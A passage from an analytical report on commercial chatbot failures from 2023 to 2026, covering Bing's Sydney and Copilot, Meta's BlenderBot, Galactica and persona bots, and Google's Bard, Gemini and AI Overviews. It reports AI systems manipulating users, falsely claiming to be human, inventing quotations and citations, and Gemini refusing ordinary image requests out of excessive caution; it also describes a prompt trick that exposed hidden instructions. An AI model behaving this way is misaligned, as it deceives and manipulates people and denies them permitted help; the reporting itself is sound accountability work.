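Microsoft was again surprised by how a chatbot behaved with the public. In its first post, the company argued that it could not build the new Bing "solely in the lab", much as Peter Lee had after Tay. That is true but incomplete, because seven years after Tay the people testing Bing still mostly used it as Microsoft expected.

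Sydney was a repeat failure when measured against Scott's broader claim and the Standard, because Microsoft had by then committed to looking for foreseeable harm before a release. It did not repeat Tay's main fault, since Lee's promise about malicious intent would not have covered a chatbot that became hostile to people who corrected it about the date. Microsoft did not present the Deployment Safety Board as a lesson from Tay, but the board was the deepest kind of safeguard the company had, and on the reported facts it failed because Microsoft did not use it.

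### Copilot and invented quotations

Microsoft's first post about the new Bing called it "Your Copilot for the Web", and by early 2024 the company was advertising it as Copilot, including during the Super Bowl. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny died that February, Molla asked Copilot for news stories about his death. According to *Microsoft’s Copilot AI search is making up fake Vladimir Putin quotes*, it responded with remarks by Putin from press conferences that had never taken place.

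The invented quotations were less lurid than Sydney's obviously absurd declaration of love, but arguably worse for a search engine, because a fake quotation from a head of state looks just like a real one. Microsoft was also promoting its AI to newsrooms and a journalism school at the time.

In February 2023 Microsoft said it planned to send the model four times as much grounding data for questions with direct, factual answers, such as the numbers in financial reports. Later that month Jordi Ribas, who ran its search business, said his team still needed to reduce inaccuracies. More source material makes a model more likely to find the right answer, but the model can still add things the sources never contained. An output check could prevent this at least for quotations, by searching the retrieved pages for the quoted words and blocking the answer if they were missing.

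The Putin quotations are therefore a mild repeat failure. Microsoft had promised improvement without saying how much, and the one specific measure it described addressed the model's input but did not check its output. The session caps could not have helped, because a chatbot can invent a quotation in a short conversation.

### Assistants that seem human

Microsoft now argues against human-like assistants that appear to be conscious. The company's conduct in 2023 gives only limited support for dating this position to that year, although it would be a natural lesson to draw from Sydney, which told a user that it wanted to be alive and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

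Microsoft publicly explained Sydney as a problem of tone and confusion. It did not suggest in either of its two February posts that a chatbot should not present itself as having feelings. In the first, it even welcomed people's use of chat for "social entertainment" as an example of new technology finding its market. Soon afterwards, Microsoft introduced a creative style that users could choose, which gave the model more leeway.

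The best evidence for a connection between Sydney and Microsoft's present position is the block on questions about feelings, which Microsoft added within days. In practice, the block stopped the chatbot from talking about an inner life, which is much of what the present position requires. But it was a patch, and Microsoft stated no principle that would have applied to its next product.

Microsoft may have learned the right lesson late, and Sydney may well have influenced people there who never said so in public. The company's current position would be a launch rule if it let someone there hold back an assistant for seeming too human. As a public argument, it commits Microsoft to less than the Deployment Safety Board did, and even the board did not stop the test in India.

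## BlenderBot, Galactica and companion personas at Meta, 2022 to 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public on 5 August 2022. Within days it had repeated an antisemitic stereotype, claimed that Donald Trump was still president and insulted Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. That November the company took down the public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific text, after three days. Both were research projects that adults had to seek out. Meta got into much more serious trouble in 2025 over chatbot products inside its social apps, where teenagers could use them. Meta staff had approved written rules that allowed some of these chatbots' worst behaviour.

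### BlenderBot 3

BlenderBot 3 was a conversational version of OPT-175B, Meta's language model. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) explain in *BlenderBot 3* that the chatbot decided before each reply whether to search the web. If it searched, it wrote a query, copied out a relevant passage from the results and based its reply on that passage. It also kept notes from the conversation, such as the colour of the user's cat, and could look them up later.

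The researchers cited Tay as a warning about hostile users. Unlike Tay, BlenderBot did not learn while it was running. Meta planned to retrain it only in large batches, after filtering the public's contributions. The team compared filtering methods on a test in which half the contributors were trolls. Ordinary training produced a model with an error rate of 31%. The best filter, which judged each person's record as well as each message, cut that to 12%, close to the 8% a perfect filter would have achieved.

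Meta also ran a separate safety program that checked both the user's messages and BlenderBot's draft replies. If either looked unsafe, BlenderBot changed the subject. This went further than the filter on Microsoft's Zo.

CNN's Thorbecke (2022), in *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*, described conversations in which BlenderBot claimed there was plenty of evidence of a stolen election. It also claimed to be alive and human, to watch anime and to have an Asian wife. The Australian Computer Society reported that BlenderBot had called Zuckerberg "too creepy and manipulative". Fortune (2022) described a screenshot in which it wrote that Jews were "overrepresented among America's super rich". Jeff Horwitz, the journalist who posted the screenshot, reported on Meta's chatbot rules for Reuters three years later.

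Much of this probably came from the training data, which included many Reddit discussions. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, suggested to Thorbecke that Trump was president in most of the text the model had learned from. A web search would have corrected that, but BlenderBot used only the latest message to determine whether to search, and it may not have searched. The anime and the wife probably came from the fine-tuning. To give the model a personality, Meta had fine-tuned it on conversations in which people talked about themselves, and it then described itself in the same way. The safety program had learned mainly from examples of toxic and hostile messages, so a politely worded stereotype could get past it.

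Meta kept the demo online. In a note added to the launch post by Meta AI (2022), Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies "painful" to see but argued that public demos were necessary to close the gap between research systems and ones fit for products. She added that users had to be over 18 and agree not to provoke offensive replies on purpose. In feedback covering 260,000 messages, she wrote, users had flagged only 0.11% of replies as inappropriate.

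That figure greatly understated the problem. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) studied about 227,000 conversations from the demo's first three and a half months. Users had flagged 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, but paid raters who judged samples of the replies put the true share at 1.1%. That implies roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies among nearly 2.8 million, while users had flagged about 2,300. The raters also thought nearly half of the flagged replies were good.

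In the same study, about 30% of users held adversarial or toxic conversations with BlenderBot. In those conversations, 2.4% of its replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in ordinary ones. Ordinary conversations were much more common, so by a rough estimate they still produced more than a third of the inappropriate replies, and trolls were only partly to blame.

The researchers then retrained the model on the data they had collected. Raters judged 94.4% of the new version's replies good, up from 85.3%, and it gave safer answers in difficult conversations. Meta also published the conversations of participating users so that others could learn from them. Of the failures so far, this is the best example of learning by releasing, because the company measured the fault, reduced it and made its findings public. But the improved model was another research chatbot, and Meta's product teams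 had no obligation to use the findings.

In the launch post, Meta AI also wrote that long-term safety was an important part of a good chatbot, "even if it means sacrificing engagingness in the short term".

### Why Galactica invented papers

Galactica was supposed to help scientists cope with the volume of scientific literature. According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta advertised that it could summarise papers, solve mathematical problems, and write encyclopaedia articles and scientific code. Users soon found that it wrote fluent, authoritative-sounding nonsense and cited papers that did not exist. Meta withdrew the demo on 17 November 2022.

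Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) wanted Galactica to replace the search engine as the main way into scientific knowledge. They trained the model on a carefully chosen collection, with 48 million papers making up 83% of the text and only a small amount of ordinary web pages. It seems reasonable to expect a model trained this way to get its references right.

In Galactica's training text, the researchers put each reference between special markers, as a title and an author's surname. The model generated a reference word by word, like any other sentence, rather than looking it up, and no part of the system checked it against a list of real papers. If a paper had often been cited in similar passages of that text, the most likely words were its actual title; otherwise, they were a title that sounded right and a plausible surname.

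The researchers chose to identify papers by title, knowing the risk of invented citations. They had also tried identifying each paper by a code, and found that titles led to more accurate citations but also more invented ones, at least in smaller models.

Meta's own tests suggest how often Galactica cited the wrong paper. The researchers took 1,869 passages from real papers, removed the reference and asked the model to supply it. The largest version gave the right paper 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search tool they tested. They reasonably counted this as a success. However, a search tool can return only papers in its index, so its wrong answers are still real papers that a reader can open and reject. Galactica's wrong answers could be papers that didn't exist, and an accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

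Galactica's carefully chosen training data improved its truthfulness only modestly. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that measures whether a model's answers are true, the largest Galactica scored 26%, against 21% for OPT-175B, the model on which BlenderBot 3 was built. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data alone does not explain why language models struggle with such questions. A model trained on true sentences learns what they look like, so it can still produce false sentences that look similar.

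Galactica did well on the fault that had embarrassed Meta in August. It produced less toxic language than comparable models and scored better on most tests for stereotypes, but it still fabricated science.

### The defence of Galactica

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained about the negative public response to Galactica, according to academics writing in The Conversation. He blamed people who had casually misused the demo. Some users did ask it for absurd articles to mock the results. But Meta had invited people to use it for summaries and articles, and a scientist who asked for a reference and received an invented one had not misused it.

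"Galactica: A Large Language Model for Science" makes a better defence of the model. It says Galactica probably needed additions before production use because it still favoured popular papers. It calls a way to verify a model's output "critical" for production use and says there is a strong case for adding grounding. Galactica also helped write the paper, including by suggesting missing citations. That is a sensible use, since researchers who know their field can recognise a false reference or look it up before publication.

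These warnings are a good defence of the research, but they make the public demo harder to justify. Only three months earlier, BlenderBot 3's developers had built it to copy passages from retrieved pages so that it would avoid made-up facts. Taylor and colleagues deliberately left retrieval out of Galactica to see how far a model could get on memory alone. That was a legitimate experiment, but visitors to the demo encountered the model as a writing tool.

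Galactica was not a repeat failure, because Meta's announcements after BlenderBot concerned offensive replies and hostile users. Its withdrawal was a partial patch, since the model's code stayed available. In a VentureBeat article a year later, Pineau said there had been "a lot of good lessons learned".

### Chatbots with characters

Meta's next public embarrassments involved personas. In 2023 it introduced characters based on celebrities, which it later withdrew. In January 2025, after users complained, it deleted AI profiles it had been running on its social networks. Removing a character doesn't change what the remaining ones are allowed to do.

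The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with test accounts posing as minors. Fast Company reported that some of Meta's sexually suggestive chatbots resembled children. At about the same time, the advocacy group ParentsTogether Action issued an advisory on the harm Meta's chatbot could do to children, according to Common Dreams.

Adults were at risk too. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* summarises a Reuters report from August 2025 about a retiree who talked with a flirtatious female persona on one of Meta's services. The persona reportedly convinced him that it was a real person and invited him to an address in New York. He had an accident on the way and died.

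BlenderBot had also claimed to be human in 2022. Users could mark a reply they disliked as off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, or like spam, but had no separate option for this claim. It was a curiosity to people who had just agreed that the bot might make untrue statements, but far more dangerous from a character that flirted with people in an app where they also talked to their friends.

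### What the leaked standards allowed

On the same day, Reuters published a report on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's internal rules for these chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* gives the full account. The standards ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta AI, the company's general assistant, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

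The most damaging passages concerned children. The standards permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive. One example of an acceptable reply complimented a shirtless eight-year-old on the child's body. The standards prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but that limit did not cover teenagers. Meta says that other policies prohibited sexual role-play between adults and minors.

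The rest of the document was a mixture of strict and surprisingly permissive rules:

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people | Hate speech in general |
| False claims | An article alleging that a living British royal has a sexually transmitted infection, if it states that the claim is untrue | The same article without that statement |
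| Sexualised images of Taylor Swift | Answering a request for a topless picture with one of her holding an enormous fish | The topless picture |
| Violent images | A boy punching a girl in the face, or adults punching an elderly person | One small girl impaling another |
| Professional advice | General information | Definitive legal, medical or financial advice, in words such as "I recommend" |

The standards said that acceptable outputs were not necessarily ideal "or even preferable". This is normal for such a document, because people who grade a model's answers need to know the limit of what is acceptable, and examples near that limit will always look worse than typical answers. It is a fair defence of the picture of Swift and the fish, but not of the passages on children, because the problem there was the limit itself.

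Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about, and it declined to share the updated document. It did not comment on the examples about race, the British royal, Swift or violence.

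An advocate quoted by Common Dreams rejected the idea that the standards were a mistake, calling them "a system designed to normalize inappropriate interactions with minors". The Reuters account contains no evidence that anyone at Meta intended that. But whoever wrote the passages had thought about how far a chatbot could go with a child and at what age the rule should change, and several departments then approved the result. Perhaps few of the approvers read all 200 pages, in which case Meta's reviewers missed the most important error in the document.

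### A wrong rule and a faulty model

When BlenderBot repeated a stereotype, Meta could check the reply against its own standards and see a fault. The same check would not have flagged a chatbot that flirted with a child in the ways those standards allowed.

A bad rule is more dangerous than a bad reply because the rule affects several layers of control at once. Contractors who followed the standards during fine-tuning would have had no reason to mark a romantic reply to a child as unacceptable, so training would not have discouraged it. Testers who followed them would have passed the reply, an output filter built to enforce them would have let it through, and a reviewer could have closed a complaint about it. Every layer could have worked as intended, whereas in the earlier failures one layer was faulty and another failed to catch it.

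Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' regulation of speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that a platform producing troubling material itself differs from letting a user post it. Meta had also decided in advance, in a written rule, that some of that material was acceptable, which changes who is responsible.

A company can correct bad rules in an afternoon, but a model trained under them will keep behaving the same way until someone retrains it or adds a filter. The company also has to rerun any tests the model passed under the old rules. Stone addressed the document in his statement but did not say whether Meta had done any of this.

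### Whether 2022 had any bearing on 2025

BlenderBot's researchers had learned how to find inappropriate replies and stop trolls from teaching a model to produce them. Those lessons were useful, but they could not help when Meta itself had defined the wrong replies as appropriate. Meta had also presented them as research findings and statements of belief, which did not bind the people who wrote rules for its products.

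Meta moved backwards on age restrictions. In 2022 it required users of its experimental chatbot to be over 18, but three years later its standards included an example conversation with an eight-year-old. Markey, a US senator who had already urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots, pointed out that the company claims not to allow children on its platforms.

In 2022 Meta was prepared, at least in principle, to make a chatbot less engaging in order to make it safer. By 2025 Zuckerberg had reportedly told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* (Belanger, 2025). This suggests why a rule that kept romantic conversations going might have met little resistance, though it does not prove that he knew of the passages on children.

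The standards are therefore at most a weak repeat of BlenderBot's failure. The passage on race comes closest, since Pineau had been pained by a stereotype that BlenderBot produced by accident, and the standards later let Meta AI write a worse one on request. The stronger case for a repeated failure is Meta's conduct between April and August 2025, when the Journal had already told it what its chatbots would do with accounts posing as minors. Anyone looking into that report should have checked what the rules permitted, yet the passages on romance with children stayed in place until Reuters asked about them. Either nobody checked, or somebody did and left them in. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, asked for every version of the standards, which would help show which of these happened.

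### Changes for teenagers

Meta's more recent changes mostly add safeguards around the model. In July 2026 it announced that it would alert parents when a teenager's conversations with its AI suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). *Meta AI will bring parents into the loop when teens mention self-harm* (Mangalam, 2026) added that people would review sensitive conversations. Human review is a real process change because a person could notice a problem that the software has missed or made worse.

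The following month Meta reached an agreement on protecting teenagers with 51 attorneys general, announced in Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026).

On 5 October 2026 Meta extended parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). They can see topics from the past seven days, and the feature launched worldwide (CoRRiENTE, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始。質問トピックやコンテンツを管理可能に*, 2026). Parents can also restrict what their teenagers do in the app (MediaPost, *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns*, 2026).

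Showing parents only the topics is a defensible compromise, because a teenager who knows that a parent can read every word may stop asking about things they need help with. But the fault in 2025 was what the chatbots said, which a list of topics does not show. A conversation that begins with homework and turns romantic might be listed as homework. Supervision also does nothing for teenagers who registered as adults or whose parents never turn it on.

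Parents still depend on Meta to get the replies right, and Meta has not published its current rules for them. The most direct outside check would be to repeat the Journal's tests, using similar prompts and accounts with a stated age under 18, and publish how often the chatbots comply. Complaint counts would be a poor substitute, because BlenderBot's adult users flagged at most about a tenth of its inappropriate replies, and a 14-year-old enjoying a conversation has even less reason to report it.

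## The Bard launch error and Gemini's images of people at Google, 2023 to 2024

Google announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, a little over two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bard's first advertisement contained a false statement about a telescope, and on 8 February Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value. In February 2024, after Google had renamed the chatbot Gemini, it generated pictures of Nazi soldiers of various races and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and promised more testing, as it had a year earlier. Critics blamed Google's haste for both the unchecked fact in the advertisement and the overcorrection for bias in the pictures.

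### A mistake in an advertisement

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, introduced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). The chatbot ran on a small version of LaMDA, Google's conversational language model, and drew on information from the web. In a short animation, a parent asked Bard which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old. One of Bard's answers was that the telescope had taken "the very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had already taken one in 2004 with the Very Large Telescope in Chile.

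Astrophysicist Grant Tremblay corrected Bard's error on Twitter on 7 February, according to Neowin's *Google's Bard chatbot AI gets its facts wrong about the James Webb* (2023). He added that an ordinary Google search gave the right answer. The next day Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9%. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after AI Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) also attributed the fall to a Google event that morning, which gave no details of when Bard would be added to the search engine. Microsoft had presented its new Bing a day earlier, so it is unclear how much of Alphabet's $100 billion loss in market value was due to Bard's error.

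Bard's mistake was easy to make. NASA (2022) announced the James Webb telescope's first direct image of a planet outside the solar system under a headline that called it Webb's "first-ever", and mentioned only near the end that the Hubble telescope had taken such images before. Fox News' *NASA's James Webb releases first direct image of a planet* made the same mistake as Bard, calling it the first such image by any telescope. Bard may therefore have accurately repeated a bad source, in which case grounding its answer in search results would have helped only if the search had also found a better source.

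A Google spokesperson told Reuters that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process". The spokesperson said Google would combine outside feedback with its own tests to make sure that Bard's answers met a high standard of quality, safety and "groundedness in real-world information". Pichai had already made that promise in almost the same words in his post, before anyone had noticed the error. Google was therefore restating an existing plan, and it did not address the more obvious need to check the advertisement.

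Many employees were embarrassed by the announcement, which came before the public could use Bard. On an internal forum for jokes, they called it "rushed, botched, and un-Googley", according to Computing's *Google employees criticise Sundar Pichai over bungled launch of Bard*. Business Insider's *Google workers call Bard AI announcement 'rushed', 'botched'* (2023) quotes another post that complained of "rushing Bard to market in a panic".

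### The warnings before Bard's release

Google tested Bard widely before releasing it on 21 March 2023. Business Insider reported that Pichai asked every employee to spend two to four hours on it. Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran the search business, sent staff guidance on rewriting Bard's bad answers so that it could learn from the better ones (Tech.co's *Google CEO Wants Employees To Fix Problematic Bard AI Chatbot* quotes the memo). By the release, about 80,000 employees had helped with testing and Google had invited 10,000 other "trusted testers" (Prakash, 2023, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*).

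Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that one employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an employee's internal message whose heading called the chatbot "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

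In March, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group, which checked products against the company's AI principles, recommended blocking Bard's release. Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people cited in The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Gennai denied playing anything down. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added to the list of risks, and that senior leaders then approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead.

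If she is right, the reviewers lost power, since they could describe a danger but had no say over the release. Bloomberg's sources said that in December 2022 Google's leaders decided the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them experiments. By using that label, the company also took the launch decision away from the people who had studied the risks.

After ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, also told the executives on its review council for advanced technology to fast-track AI projects. Gennai told her staff that month that some compromises might be necessary. Google scored its products in several categories before release. Child safety still required 100%, but she thought 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", meaning the reduction of bias. In 2024, by contrast, Google's trouble came from trying too hard to reduce one kind of bias.

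In Google's defence, it opened Bard first to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain, and some employees believed that it was safer than rival chatbots. Neither Bloomberg nor The New York Times reported that anyone had been harmed by following its advice. On its first day, Bard mildly embarrassed Google by siding with the US government when a security researcher asked about the government's antitrust case against the company. But the warnings were about rare and dangerous answers, and the quiet first few weeks were poor evidence of how likely such answers were.

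### How Gemini drew the wrong people

In early February 2024 Google added pictures of people to Gemini. Users soon posted its pictures of Black and Asian men as America's Founding Fathers, along with female popes and non-white Vikings. The trouble began with a problem in earlier image generators, which learn from pictures on the web and copy the stereotypes in them. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* reports that OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time when users asked for a CEO or a director. The Washington Post (2024) found that Stable Diffusion XL drew only non-white people when asked to show people receiving social services, although 63% of Americans on food stamps were white.

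Companies usually changed users' prompts instead of retraining the model on better data. In July 2022 OpenAI began adding words such as "Black" or "female" to some prompts without showing them to the user. Gemini appears to have worked in much the same way. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) explained that Gemini added its own interpretation to the request and passed it to Imagen 2, a separate Google model that drew the pictures.

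A request that Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reproduced, for an illustration of a German soldier in 1943, would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The user types the request, which does not mention race or sex.
2. Gemini writes prompts for Imagen 2. Because the request leaves ethnicity open, Gemini adds a term to each prompt to produce a range of people. One prompt might now ask for a South Asian soldier in the German army of 1943, and another for a Black one.
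3. Imagen 2 draws what each prompt describes. The uniform looks right because the prompt still contains the country and the year, and the soldier has the added ethnicity because the prompt contains that too.
4. Gemini shows the pictures without the added words, so they look like its answer to a question about history.

Imagen 2 worked correctly in this example, and the mistake was in the rule for when to add terms to the prompt. OpenAI had said its version applied when a prompt didn't specify race or gender, as with "firefighter". "1943 German soldier" doesn't specify a race either, but the country and date make some results absurd. Ars Technica also showed inaccurate results for a prompt that asked for a "historically accurate" medieval British king.

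Google did not publish the instructions, so this account depends on outside evidence. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding terms to prompts, or it might have been generating, for example, ten pictures and putting those of people with darker skin first, so that they made up most of the four displayed. The evidence favours added terms, because when some users ended their requests with "with a sign that says", the hidden words appeared on the sign in the picture. McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that, about two weeks before Google paused the feature, the AI specialist Peter Gostev had also published a prompt that revealed the added ethnicities.

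The effect was uneven. Shortly before the pause, a Washington Post reporter asked for an engineer, a teacher and a handsome man, among others, and got pictures of white people. Google may already have adjusted the instructions by then, or the added terms may have been random, a possibility Mitchell raised. Added words also don't always change a picture much. In an example from Brookings, a request for "a group of rich people" became a detailed prompt for a diverse group, but slightly fewer than half of the 20 resulting pictures showed any diversity of skin tone.

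### Why it refused ordinary requests

In a separate fault, Gemini refused a request for a picture of a white person, saying that the request "reinforces harmful stereotypes", according to Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures*. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* reported that Gemini would draw a glamour shot of a couple from some ethnic groups but not of a white couple.

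Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation on 23 February in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that the tuning meant to show a range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a ...". The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and had wrongly treated harmless prompts as sensitive. He said a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

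Raghavan did not say what had made the model more cautious. A likely reason is that models learn to refuse from examples, and examples of racist requests contain words for races. Microsoft's Zo had a cruder version of the problem when its filter reacted to the words "bar mitzvah". If Gemini's training made it more likely to refuse requests that named white people, the two faults would have made each other worse, because a user who got a historically inaccurate picture of a Viking and asked for a white one could have been refused.

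### What Google promised

On 21 February Jack Krawczyk, who managed the product, said Google would adjust how Gemini handled historical requests but would keep showing a range of people for open ones, such as someone walking a dog. The next morning Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people while it worked on the feature. Raghavan promised significant improvements and "extensive testing" before turning the feature back on, and warned that Gemini might still produce embarrassing results.

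Pichai went further in a memo to staff on 27 February, which Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) published in full. By then people were also complaining about Gemini's written answers, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai promised:

- structural changes
- updated product guidelines
- improved launch processes
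- robust evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a product fail
- technical recommendations

The red-teaming and evaluations would be process changes. "Improved launch processes" could have meant a launch rule, but the memo did not say who would be able to stop a release. In April 2024 Google's *Building for our AI future* gave some of the missing detail. The company was standardising launch requirements for AI features, spending more on red-teaming, and moving its responsible AI researchers to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. It had already moved other responsibility staff to its central trust and safety team. Standard requirements could fix the problem the Bard reviewers had faced, but only if a product that fails them is held back.

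The same requirements would soon apply to AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google put above its search results that May.

Later in 2024 Google also moved the Gemini app's team from the search and ads business to DeepMind. Peers, in *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, treated this mainly as a way to compete better with OpenAI, so it is doubtful that the move belongs with the promises after the image failure. Google reorganises for many reasons. An anonymous engineer told Fortune (2026) that when something isn't working there, the usual answer is "a huge reorg" and a reallocation of computing power.

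Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August 2024, six months after pausing it. Keeping a popular feature off for that long while competing with OpenAI is the best evidence that Raghavan meant what he wrote. Google handled its failure better than Microsoft handled Tay, which Microsoft accidentally put back on Twitter within days.

How well the repair worked is harder to judge. In early March 2024, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini should already be "at least 80% better", but he was talking about the test cases Google had covered, and the original failure was in cases it hadn't. Google's later image models have more chances to catch a historical mistake. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana)* describes one, Gemini 3 Pro Image, that refines the composition in a "thinking" step before it draws and can look up facts through Google Search.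 A model that works out what an army looked like in 1943 before drawing it has less need of a blanket rule.

That doesn't settle what Gemini should draw for "a CEO". A company could stop its image generator from drawing racially diverse Nazis by deleting the terms it adds to prompts, but the old stereotypes would then come back. Tests of a fix have to include both historical and generic requests, since a good result on one can hide a failure on the other. OpenAI included a section on "Ahistorical and Unrealistic Bias" in its safety document for a later image generator, and Willison thought Gemini's early missteps had inspired it.

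### Whether the two failures share a cause

Brin blamed the image failure mostly on "not thorough testing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on*), and Google had also talked about rigorous testing after the telescope error. But almost any product failure can be blamed on poor testing. The more interesting claim is that Google's way of deciding on launches, under pressure from ChatGPT, produced both failures.

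There is good evidence that Google developed Bard under pressure. The order to fast-track AI projects, the reviewers who could not block a release and the complaints from staff all date from within a few months of the advertisement. In *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, Victor described managers who told the team to work at "Bard speed". Legal reviews could begin and end in a day, and features that used to take a quarter took a week. Some of this probably carried over to Gemini, which was the same product under a new name. Semafor's reporter saw the image failure as a sign of how fast Google was moving.

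Mitchell, whom Google fired in 2021, wrote in Time that the company had not worked through how people would foreseeably use the feature. She said her guess was that the employees best able to do this had too little influence, which fits what happened to Gennai's reviewers.

There is a serious case, however, that the two failures did not share a cause. According to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE (2024) summarised, Google let Gemini draw people only after several internal reviews, although it did not test every way the feature might go wrong. That suggests the team did not skip its checks. The bias correction that led Gemini to draw Founding Fathers who were not white was itself a product of caution. Google Research (2023) had written that fairness and inclusion should be "top-line performance goals" for image generation, and Mitchell, a critic of the company, thought Gemini's developers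 had got that part largely right.

Other companies made the same mistake. The hidden terms OpenAI added to prompts led to some awkward pictures in 2022, and Ars Technica noticed similar insertions in Meta's image generator in December 2023. These companies had different managers and launch procedures but made similar errors, which suggests that the technique was more at fault than Google's launch decisions. Google got most of the attention partly because of its size and the surrounding political argument. Alphabet lost about $90 billion in market value, and Musk, who owned a competing AI company, helped spread the pictures.

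The blocked reviewers could not have prevented the telescope error in the Bard advertisement. They wrote their assessment in March, a month after the error became public, and they were judging the chatbot, not the advertisement. Whoever approved the animation could have prevented the error with a five-minute search.

Haste explains Bard's release quite well and plausibly explains the error in its advertisement, but it only partly explains Gemini's images. Even with more time, Google might still have released Gemini with the wrong rule if none of its reviewers had thought to request an image of a historical figure.

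The pictures count as a repeat failure, though a mild one. In 2023 Google had promised that this chatbot's answers would meet a high standard of groundedness in real-world information, and a picture of a Black soldier in Hitler's army plainly does not. To keep that promise in full, Google would have had to try a few requests about the past. Gostev's post showing what Gemini was adding to requests had been public for about two weeks.

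## AI Overviews at Google and whether the fixes held, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, while Gemini was still blocked from generating images of people, Google began showing AI Overviews, AI-written answers at the top of search results, to everyone in the United States. Within about a week, people were sharing screenshots of Overviews that took a joke about eating rocks seriously and suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. At the end of the month, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the errors and announced fixes for whole classes of them. Because anyone can type a question into Google, outsiders have been able to check these fixes more thoroughly than most promises about chatbots.

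### How Google produces an Overview

Google first decides whether a search should have an Overview. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) gives two conditions for showing one. The AI answer should add something to the ordinary results, and Google should have high confidence in its quality.

According to Google's description, quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*, the system next checks that the top-ranked pages are relevant to the search and passes extracts from them to a Gemini model. The model may run related searches to cover other parts of the question. It then writes an answer based on the results and links to pages that support it.

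Errors can occur at any of these steps. Google may answer a question it shouldn't, the search may find a bad page, or the model may misread a good one. Reid argued in Google's post *AI Overviews* that Overviews "generally don't 'hallucinate'" the way other language models do, because Google built them to show only information that top web results support.

### Rocks and glue

Reid's main example was the search "How many rocks should I eat?" Almost nobody had written seriously about the question, and Reid called this lack of good pages a data void. One of the few pages that dealt with it was a satirical article republished on a geological software company's website, and the Overview faithfully linked to that page.

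The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where some of the posts Google picked up were sarcastic or trolling. In *Some goofy results from 'AI Overviews' in Google Search*, Willison (2024) blamed satirical articles in The Onion and jokes on Reddit, and called gullibility a fundamental trait of language models. Reid also said that the model had misread a page in a small number of cases.

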